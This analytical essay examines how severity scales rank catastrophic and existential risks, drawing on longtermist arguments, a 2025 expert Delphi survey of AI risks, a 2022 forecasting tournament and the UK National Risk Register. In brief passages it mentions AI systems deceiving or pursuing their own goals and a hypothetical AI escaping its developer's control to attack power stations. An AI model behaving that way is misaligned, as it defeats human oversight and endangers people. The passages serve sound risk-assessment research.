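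$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Eliminating the risk for one century is worth just one extra century, however high the risk was. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent but also shortens the future that prevention protects, and the two effects cancel out.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk so sharply. But he leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could do so by enabling a single authority to manage the other dangers. This is a large omission for AI risk, because AI may determine both whether humanity survives and how long it lasts afterwards.

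*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be far below 0.1% a year. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years a very high or very low probability. If Beckstead is right, the average number of future lives is still enormous, since a 1% chance of Bostrom's full future adds $10^{14}$ lives to it. Thorstad's assumed constant risk rules out such a chance. His models show how much the gap between extinction and a mass-casualty event depends on forecasts for distant centuries, but they don't establish that the gap is small.

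### Very large stakes and tiny probabilities

Counting future lives makes it much easier for speculative scenarios to take priority over well-understood dangers. If extinction would mean the loss of $10^{16}$ lives, a one-in-40-trillion chance of it outranks a cyberattack with 200 expected deaths, and supporters of a scenario could answer any doubt about its probability by imagining a larger future. A government that took the arithmetic literally could also have to let a billion people die for a tiny reduction in the odds of extinction. Critics call this fanaticism, and some would allow decision-makers to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

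Shulman and Thornley's estimates are far larger than that. A rule that ignored probabilities below one in a million would not exclude their 10% estimate for AI or the 0.1-percentage-point reduction they expect from their programme. The objection is stronger against a single project, which might change the risk by one part in a billion. But a strict cut-off is a problem even then, because a thousand projects could each fall below it and together make a real difference.

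Someone who rejects fanaticism can still believe that extinction is a million times worse than the 99% war. They object to multiplying that severity by a very small probability, so they need a rule about probabilities and can keep the severity scale as it is.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Torres distinguishes how many people a harm affects at one time from how long the harm lasts, and argues that a permanent, repressive world government could prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as extinction would. By contrast, a pandemic that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion survivors, who could rebuild and prepare for the next pandemic.

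The objection that people who will never exist don't count is much weaker against permanent tyranny, because its victims will exist. They would not have been born under a freer government, but that doesn't matter if the No-Difference View is correct. Someone who gives no weight to unborn generations after extinction could therefore consider permanent tyranny worse than extinction. People who do give those generations weight need not consider extinction the worst outcome either. Grey and Segerie describe "suffering risks", futures in which trillions of beings, perhaps including artificial minds, suffer more than everyone in history combined. A scale that ends at extinction would also have a severity ceiling, because it could not rate such futures as worse than extinction.

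People weighed political freedom against survival throughout the Cold War. McMahan (1986), writing on nuclear deterrence, considers someone who thinks it "better to be red than dead". That person might choose a policy that made nuclear war less likely and Soviet domination more likely, as long as the risk of domination didn't rise much more than the risk of war fell. The Soviet Union collapsed five years after McMahan wrote this. Assessors can tell that extinction is permanent, but they have to guess whether a government is, and one that looks permanent may still fall.

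To belong in a separate class, an event would have to cause a loss that is both permanent and drastic for humanity as a whole. Bostrom's grid includes events that meet only one of these criteria, such as the permanent but barely noticeable loss of one beetle species, and a crushing global tyranny that lasts only a short time.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Events that would each be rated moderate can also add up to an irreversible outcome. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" path, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

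Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, governments and companies watch people constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

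A risk register would probably list the fabricated media, the surveillance, the unemployment and the blackout separately, and so miss how they combine. Suppose a major blackout has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible collapse in a healthy society, and each of five kinds of damage multiplies that chance by ten. The first kind raises it to one in 100,000, which hardly seems worth recording. The fifth raises it from 1% to 10%. The same damage adds 10,000 times as much risk when it comes fifth as when it comes first, so no fixed severity rating could describe it.

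The scenario's weak point is the claim that nobody recovers. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connections explain how a collapse could spread but not why it would last, and the world did recover from COVID-19. Bostrom holds that any plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why nobody rebuilds. One possibility is that the collapse ends in a dictatorship whose AI surveillance can prevent any revolt.

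Kasirzadeh acknowledges the objection that nobody can track so many interactions, and proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A register would have the same problem even if the outcome were only a global catastrophe, because its entries would still be rated one at a time.

### What each view implies for a scale

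For those who count only the deaths of people now alive, the scale just needs more levels. Seven levels, each covering death tolls ten times larger than the one before, would span 1,000 to ten billion deaths, with extinction and a war that kills 99% of people in the top level. This scale is consistent with both Shulman and Thornley's calculation and the view that failing to create people wrongs nobody.

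If assessors count future lives, extinction may need anywhere from zero to six further levels. Before placing it on the scale, they would have to agree on the risk in distant centuries and on the chance of recovery from lesser disasters. Few organisations could do this, and a rating that moved several levels whenever someone revised a population forecast would be of little use.

A separate class for irreversible harm to humanity requires less agreement. An assessor could record the death toll on one scale and note beside it whether humanity could recover. The note would distinguish extinction from recoverable disasters, whether the assessor cared about unborn generations, loyalty to the human project or the chance to correct mistakes. It would also identify a bloodless dictatorship that humanity could not escape. Accumulative risks would need another entry to record whether an event makes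 recovery from other events harder.

A class for irreversible harms should not automatically outrank everything else. If it did, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would take priority over a likely pandemic that would kill a billion people, which would make the problem of tiny probabilities worse. Bostrom proposes a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but he describes it as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle. An organisation that marked some harms as irreversible would still have to estimate how likely they were.

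## What expert surveys show about the top band

AI catastrophes have no historical record, so estimates of their probability come mainly from asking experts. The meaning of the experts' answers depends on the severity scale in the questionnaire. A 2025 survey of 24 AI risks put extinction in the same level as much smaller harms. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction separately from lesser harms, and the order of two major risks differed between the two questions.

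### Twenty-four risks on one scale

The 2025 survey, by Saeri and colleagues, was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

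For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this description short, and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies.

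The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
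| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A risk that could cause several kinds of harm got the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the study's charts. Curtis and Carey's scale for companies uses the same rule.

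### Nearly equal averages

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
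| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or the systems' own goals. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that a race between developers or countries leads them to release unsafe systems.

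The five mean scores differ by at most 0.05, the effect of moving five of an expert's 100 points up one level, but the probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 1.7. The means are close because a move from negligible to minor harm changes the mean as much as a move from severe to catastrophic. On the financial scale, most levels start at 100 times the loss of the one before, so averaging the level numbers is like averaging logarithms. The result gives some information about a typical outcome but very little about the expected loss, which depends mostly on the worst outcomes.

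The probabilities of catastrophe separate the risks better, but even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed about severity most in the tails, where they differed sharply in how many points they gave to catastrophe.

By default, the project's website, MIT's *Delphi findings*, ranks the risks by catastrophic share. This share is the average number of points that experts assigned to catastrophe, although the site describes it as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". A figure of 20% could mean that every expert gave 20 points to catastrophe, or that a fifth of them gave all 100 and the rest gave none.

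With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The probability of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 9% for AI systems that pursue their own goals. Five risks stayed above 10%, with three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (inequality and power centralisation). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe.

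Environmental harm here means the effects of building and running AI systems, such as the energy that data centres use. Its 12% probability of "catastrophe" makes it look as dangerous as biological weapons and cyberattacks combined. But the two risks can reach the top level by different criteria, so equal probabilities don't imply equal harm. The experts who rated environmental harm may still have thought ecological collapse as likely as their colleagues thought mass killing.

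The 18 probabilities also can't be added up. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

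### Reaching the top level through money

On this scale, either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion is enough for the top level, which implies a rate of $100,000 per death. The same division for the thresholds in California's AI law, SB 53, gives $20 million per death, which is 200 times as much. At California's rate, a loss of $100 billion would correspond to only 5,000 deaths.

The dollar value per casualty isn't constant across the scale. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. To keep that rate, the top level would have to begin at $1 trillion. Money therefore counts ten times as heavily at the top level as at levels 3 and 4, so risks that mainly cause financial losses reach the top level more easily.

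Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold even lower, at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six experts, because some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. But they left the upper limit of level 4 at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion belong to no level. One expert asked which category to choose for such losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that another level would have made the survey more demanding. Extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

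Some experts' written comments show that they reached the top level through financial losses. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, experts put the damage already above a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, presumably the $100 billion threshold spread over five years. Fraud that cost $15 billion a year would total $75 billion over five years and fall into the gap. Another expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

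An expert writing about AI systems with their own goals gave an example at the same level, in which a system accidentally creates a virus "that leaks and kills humanity". At least one panel member suggested that "we may need a higher category of impact than catastrophic", but was thinking of trade wars and conflicts over AI.

The wording of the question allowed such different answers. The question covered harm from each risk over five years, so many small losses could add up to a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. It also left open whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. One expert raised this problem in a comment on medical software that underestimates how ill some patients are, since the software could be compared with a better test or with no test at all.

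These distinctions are easy to lose when the results reach the public. The University of Queensland (2026), where part of the research team works, listed the alternatives in its announcement: over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% probability of catastrophe, but that figure doesn't show how much of the probability they based on deaths.

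### An illustration in expected deaths

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result of the study. It uses a representative death toll for each level: zero for levels 1 and 2, 10 for level 3, 10,000 for level 4, and $T$ for level 5.

The mean severity $m$ and the probability of catastrophe $p_5$ limit how many deaths the lower levels can contribute. Level 4 has its largest possible share when all the remaining points are in level 1, which gives

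$$p_4 = \frac{m - 1 - 4p_5}{3}.$$

For dangerous capabilities, this is (3.49 − 1 − 0.86)/3, or 54%. The lower levels then add at most 5,400 expected deaths, and no more than 6,400 for any of the five risks. This is small compared with the top level's contribution, so expected deaths are close to $p_5 \times T$.

| Risk | If $T$ is 1 million | If $T$ is 100 million | If $T$ is 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
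| Dangerous capabilities | 215,000 | 21.5 million | 1.8 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 210,000 | 21 million | 1.7 billion |
| Power centralisation | 180,000 | 18 million | 1.5 billion |
| Competitive dynamics | 166,000 | 16.6 million | 1.4 billion |
| False information | 128,000 | 12.8 million | 1.1 billion |

The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone. Expected deaths vary by a factor of 8,300 with the choice of $T$, but only by a factor of 1.7 with the experts' probabilities.

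The five risks rank the same in every column only because each column assumes one death toll for all of them. In reality the tolls would differ. False information would rank above dangerous capabilities if its catastrophes killed, on average, just over 1.7 times as many people, but it seems more likely that its catastrophes would kill fewer. Suppose that one in 100 catastrophes from dangerous capabilities is human extinction, and that every other catastrophe from either risk kills two million people. Expected deaths are then 18 million for dangerous capabilities, about 70 times the 256,000 for false information, although their mean severities are close, at 3.49 and 3.44.

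Both totals would be lower if some of the probability experts assigned was for financial losses in which nobody dies. We can't tell from the survey whether it was, because experts reported only one combined probability for the top level.

Counting deaths also misses some harms completely. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there is no risk to the welfare of AI systems, but thought that if such systems could suffer, their suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Both that suffering and $100 billion in fraud would fall in the top level. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts because the scale didn't cover harm to AI systems and experts interpreted the question in different ways.

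### Asking about extinction separately

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Hadshar explains, in an account written with the institute, that participants went through four stages, refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for well-argued reasons.

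Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this most accurately received the best scores.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the time. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

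| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

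Asking about catastrophe and extinction separately changes how the risks rank. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%, so a scale with a single level for everything above 800 million deaths would put nuclear war first. But they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. They gave natural and engineered pathogens together a 1.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, close to the figure for AI, but only a 0.012% chance of causing extinction, about a thirtieth of the figure for AI.

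Which danger has more expected deaths depends on the toll of the catastrophes that people survive. Subtracting the extinction forecasts from the catastrophe forecasts gives a rough probability for these: 1.75% for AI and 3.93% for nuclear weapons. If they kill $D$ people on average and extinction kills 8.3 billion, the two risks are equal when

$$0.0175D + 0.0038 \times 8.3 \times 10^9 = 0.0393D + 0.00074 \times 8.3 \times 10^9.$$

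The solution is about 1.2 billion deaths. AI is the larger risk if the average is lower, and nuclear war if it is higher. So even after separating out extinction, a level that runs from 800 million deaths to almost everyone is too wide to settle the order. (Medians don't strictly subtract in this way, so the figure is approximate.)

When asked to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Nuclear risk came first only in a survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing efforts. Hadshar suggests that AI usually came first because participants considered it underfunded at the time, so its lead may not reflect their extinction forecasts.

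The tournament classified disasters by death toll but not by permanence, so a permanent dictatorship that killed fewer than 10% of people would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

### Why the two sets of numbers differ

The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's median estimates for AI as a whole were 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the tournament's higher threshold for a catastrophe, which was 800 million deaths instead of one million.

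The difference in death thresholds could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. In a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.6, the value Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, an event that kills over a million people has about a one-in-55 chance of killing over 800 million. Dividing the 21.5% estimate for the lower threshold by 55 gives 0.39%, close to the tournament experts' 0.35% for the higher one.

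The match is probably a coincidence. The calculation assumes that all 21.5% concerned deaths, although the Delphi scale also counted money, privacy and democracy. It also can't explain why superforecasters gave 0.01% when experts gave 0.35%. Both groups answered the same question with the same threshold, so the 35-fold difference came from the respondents.

Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament's figures are medians. If 80 out of 100 experts gave a probability of 1% and the other 20 gave 90%, the mean would be 18.8% and the median 1%. The Delphi panel was so divided about catastrophe that this difference alone could produce a large gap between the two studies' figures.

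The format of the Delphi survey may have raised its figures further. People who divide points among listed options tend to give some to each, which may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, including exposure to toxic content. One expert on toxic content called a catastrophe from it alone unlikely within five years but still kept "a small tail risk". The survey also offered no reward for accuracy. Some experts nominated themselves, and all rated the risks in their own fields, which Saeri and colleagues think may have made them more concerned than other experts.

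Some of the difference may also reflect what people learned about AI between the tournament and the Delphi study. Tournament participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Delphi experts answered three years later.

Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree, to within a factor of ten, with those of forecasting platforms. But the platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs and its financial threshold is twice as high, so the agreement is weak support for a probability of a million deaths.

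To isolate the effect of the threshold, researchers would have to ask the same people about several sizes of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a more recent survey that does this. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, and separately estimated the chance of a smaller AI disaster.

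### Checking the forecasters

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither of the tournament's two groups changed the other's views much in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Differences over how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. When participants assumed, in a survey after the tournament, that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts, which still left a sixfold gap.

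The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

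This is a limited reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low figures for AI, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

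The fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that fifth consisted of five people, and skill at predicting others' forecasts may have little to do with skill at predicting a catastrophe.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on AI development and nuclear weapons, but they will provide almost no test of the extinction forecasts. The experts' forecast of 0.02% is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%, yet humanity's survival to 2030 would be almost equally consistent with both.

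## How national risk registers have used their top band

Governments rate floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on scales much like the ones companies use. The United Kingdom keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for emergency planners and businesses. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, gives a pandemic and a failure of the water supply the same likelihood and impact ratings.

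### A pandemic and a water failure in one cell

The register covers 95 risks and linked scenarios. On the matrix in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), six of them are in the top row, "catastrophic". Two of the six, the pandemic and the water failure, share the cell for a 5% to 25% chance of happening within five years. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these examples of what each impact level means:

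| Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition appears to use the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the edition's "moderate" level as up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds.

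The 2023 edition is the latest known to give a death toll for the pandemic. In that scenario, described in the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, half the population falls ill, and of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. That is about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths, 840 times the threshold for the top level. The 2026 edition still assumes that up to half the population has symptoms.

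The water scenario has no published death toll. In the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, also from the 2023 edition, one or more treatment works in a single region fail, and tap water is unsafe even after boiling. Schools, hospitals and prisons struggle until tankers and bottled water arrive. The 2026 guide adds that an outage could last for weeks or months and might force people to move to areas that still have water, but it doesn't estimate deaths either.

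The water failure may kill far fewer than 1,000 people. Assessors score each risk on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and according to the 2026 guide, the overall rating depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The water failure reached level 5 because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than the government had expected.

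Suppose, however, that the water failure would kill just over 1,000 people. Even if it had a 25% chance of happening and the pandemic only 5%, the expected deaths would be about 250 for the water failure and 42,000 for the pandemic. The matrix would rate the two risks equally, although the pandemic's expected death toll would be about 168 times as high.

The UK government says its standard scales let people "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The scales work reasonably well for this at levels 1 to 4, where each level covers about a fivefold range of deaths. But the top level runs from about 1,000 deaths to the entire population of about 70 million, a 70,000-fold range. To compare two catastrophic risks, readers have to use the written scenarios, and those for water don't include the number needed for the comparison.

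The water entry rose four levels in 18 months, from level 1 in the January 2025 edition to level 5. If analysts had instead found that a pandemic could kill ten times as many people as they thought, the pandemic rating would have stayed the same.

Only likelihood separates the risks in the top row. The largest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks share that row with the water failure but are rated less likely, so they rank below it even if they would kill far more people. Any scale that caps severity allows this kind of reversal.

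The scale equates each death with more money at the top level than at the bottom. Level 1 begins at one death or about £1 million, and level 5 at 1,000 deaths or about £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. In the survey scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the amount per death tends to fall at higher levels.

### Deaths in other countries

Assessors mainly score harm to the UK, even when the event happens abroad. This helps to explain why "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" is at level 4, one below the water failure. A nuclear exchange between two other countries could kill millions of people there, but the score would mostly reflect the effects on British trade, food prices and security.

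A national government has good reason to plan first for its own population, but a register that counts only domestic deaths is a poor guide to global catastrophes, in which most victims would be in other countries. The UK has less than 1% of the world's people, so if a disaster killed the same share of every country's population, a count of UK deaths would leave out over 99% of the total.

### The "reasonable worst-case scenario"

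For each risk, the responsible government department writes a single main scenario, which other experts then review. The government calls this a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and defines it as the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors discount highly unlikely variations. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords inquiry report, describes it as a subjective judgement somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome.

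Planners need some limit of this kind, because a hospital can't prepare for every imaginable disease and a plan for 840,000 deaths is already hard to carry out. But readers can underestimate the whole risk if they judge it by the scenario's position on the matrix. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a tail index of about 0.6 to past epidemics. If British death tolls followed the same pattern, one in four pandemics that killed more than 840,000 people would kill more than 8.4 million. Those pandemics could account for most of the expected deaths, and the scenario deliberately excludes them.

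A separate rule excludes risks that are very unlikely in every form. According to an extract from the internal assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needs at least a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. For attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability is enough. The threshold does not depend on severity. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing all 70 million people in the UK would fall below it, despite representing 70 expected deaths a year, while a 1% annual chance of an accident that kills 200 people would meet it with two expected deaths a year.

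The government has a reasonable defence of its approach. It picks a representative set of risks, rather than listing every danger, and plans for the consequences they share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. Stockpiles and trained responders are useful whatever caused the emergency. This works for disasters of roughly the size that planners had in mind, but a mortuary plan for 2,000 deaths won't be enough for 840,000.

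### Artificial intelligence as a chronic risk

The matrix has no entry for AI as such. The government distinguishes "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from "chronic" ones, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It classes AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as chronic and assesses them in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. The government explained in the 2025 edition that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems, so it uses "futures and systems thinking" to help officials explore the implications.

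AI can still affect the matrix indirectly. Under the 2026 method, each department must consider how chronic risks make its acute ones worse, and the guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This approach captures the accumulative path that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society, better than it captures a sudden disaster. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked power stations would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event needing an emergency response, but none of the new acute risks the guide describes is of this kind.

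Officials could not settle the matter with the one-in-100,000 rule, because forecasters disagree about whether AI meets it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 0.02% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. Spread over eight years, that is about one in 40,000 a year, which would qualify. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or about one in eight million a year, far below the threshold. Both groups gave lesser AI disasters higher probabilities, so those would have a stronger claim to a place on the matrix.

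### COVID-19 as a test

In the 2017 register, the government rated both entries for new human diseases four out of five for likelihood. Pandemic influenza could infect up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. An "emerging infectious disease", a category that covered new coronaviruses, would cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100.

COVID-19, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That was over 2,000 times the death toll in the scenario for its category, but well within the range for influenza. The government had therefore anticipated a disaster of this size, but from influenza. One witness told the Lords inquiry that senior officials had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions. Another, the former minister Oliver Letwin, blamed "monomaniacal attention" to influenza.

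A scale with more levels would not have corrected this mistake, because assessors would still have placed the coronavirus scenario on one of the lower levels. The government has since replaced the influenza scenario with one that doesn't assume a particular pathogen.

Other countries did worse at estimating how large a disaster could be. Kevin Kohler's report *National Risk Assessments of Cross-Border Risks* (2023) examined nine national assessments. According to a summary by catastrophic-risk researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, Kohler found that COVID-19 had exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most of these assessments. Yet COVID-19 killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected, so a worse pandemic is easy to imagine.

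Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched the harm COVID-19 did. Even in their matrices, a worse event would fall in the same category as COVID-19.

Boyd and Wilson estimate, using the official toll, that COVID-19 caused 95% of all disaster deaths this century. This looks slightly too high. They give about 200,000 deaths each for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. With roughly seven million official COVID-19 deaths, those three disasters alone bring the share down to 92%. COVID-19 still killed many times more people than all the other disasters combined, but a matrix would show it as one dot among dozens.

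### Six invented risks

Boyd and Wilson also published a study of national risk assessments in *Risk Analysis* in March 2023. They invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls, then ranked them by expected deaths while varying the scenario (challenging or worst case), the period (one year or 50), the discount rate on future harm (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. The order of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses.

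When the six risks were plotted by likelihood and impact, B, D and F all appeared near the upper right, the area that a coloured matrix marks as the highest priority. But D had 20 times as many expected deaths as B. A careful reader might notice this from labelled logarithmic axes, but could not tell from the colours.

The factor of 20 comes from invented risks, so it shows what a matrix can hide but not how often this happens. The British pandemic and water entries are better evidence of how often it happens, because they come from a working register.

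Boyd and Wilson also found that the five national assessments they examined included few global catastrophes, if any, and Kohler reached a similar conclusion. Norway's assessment has one sentence on how a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, and nothing on the worldwide consequences. Boyd and Wilson roughly estimate that several existential risks each have more expected deaths a year than all the usual natural hazards combined, even counting only people alive today. They call the omission "a critical process error".

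Boyd and Wilson accept that the probability of such events is very uncertain, but they point out that governments tolerate large uncertainty about other risks. Switzerland kept a severe solar storm in its assessment even though its estimate of the annual probability fell 21-fold, from one in 80 in 2015 to one in 1,700 in 2020. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common than the revision implied.

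This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude global catastrophes just because their probabilities are uncertain, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of uncertainty are equal. Researchers can look for traces of past solar storms in tree rings, but they have no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson want governments to publish a ranking by expected harm, after a public debate about which scenarios, time periods and discount rates to use. Their results suggest the debate would matter a great deal, because the ranking depends on those choices.

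### The House of Lords inquiry and the government's changes

The Lords committee had access to the sensitive version of the internal assessment, which then listed about 130 risks. It concluded in December 2021 that the process was biased against unlikely but severe risks, and that scoring likelihood and impact could lead to "a false sense of confidence", particularly when setting priorities. It also criticised the government for excessive secrecy and for neglecting risks that develop slowly or set off other emergencies.

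Much of the argument was about the assessment's time frame, which was then only two years. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil emergency planning, defended the short period, arguing that uncertainty grows over longer ones. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

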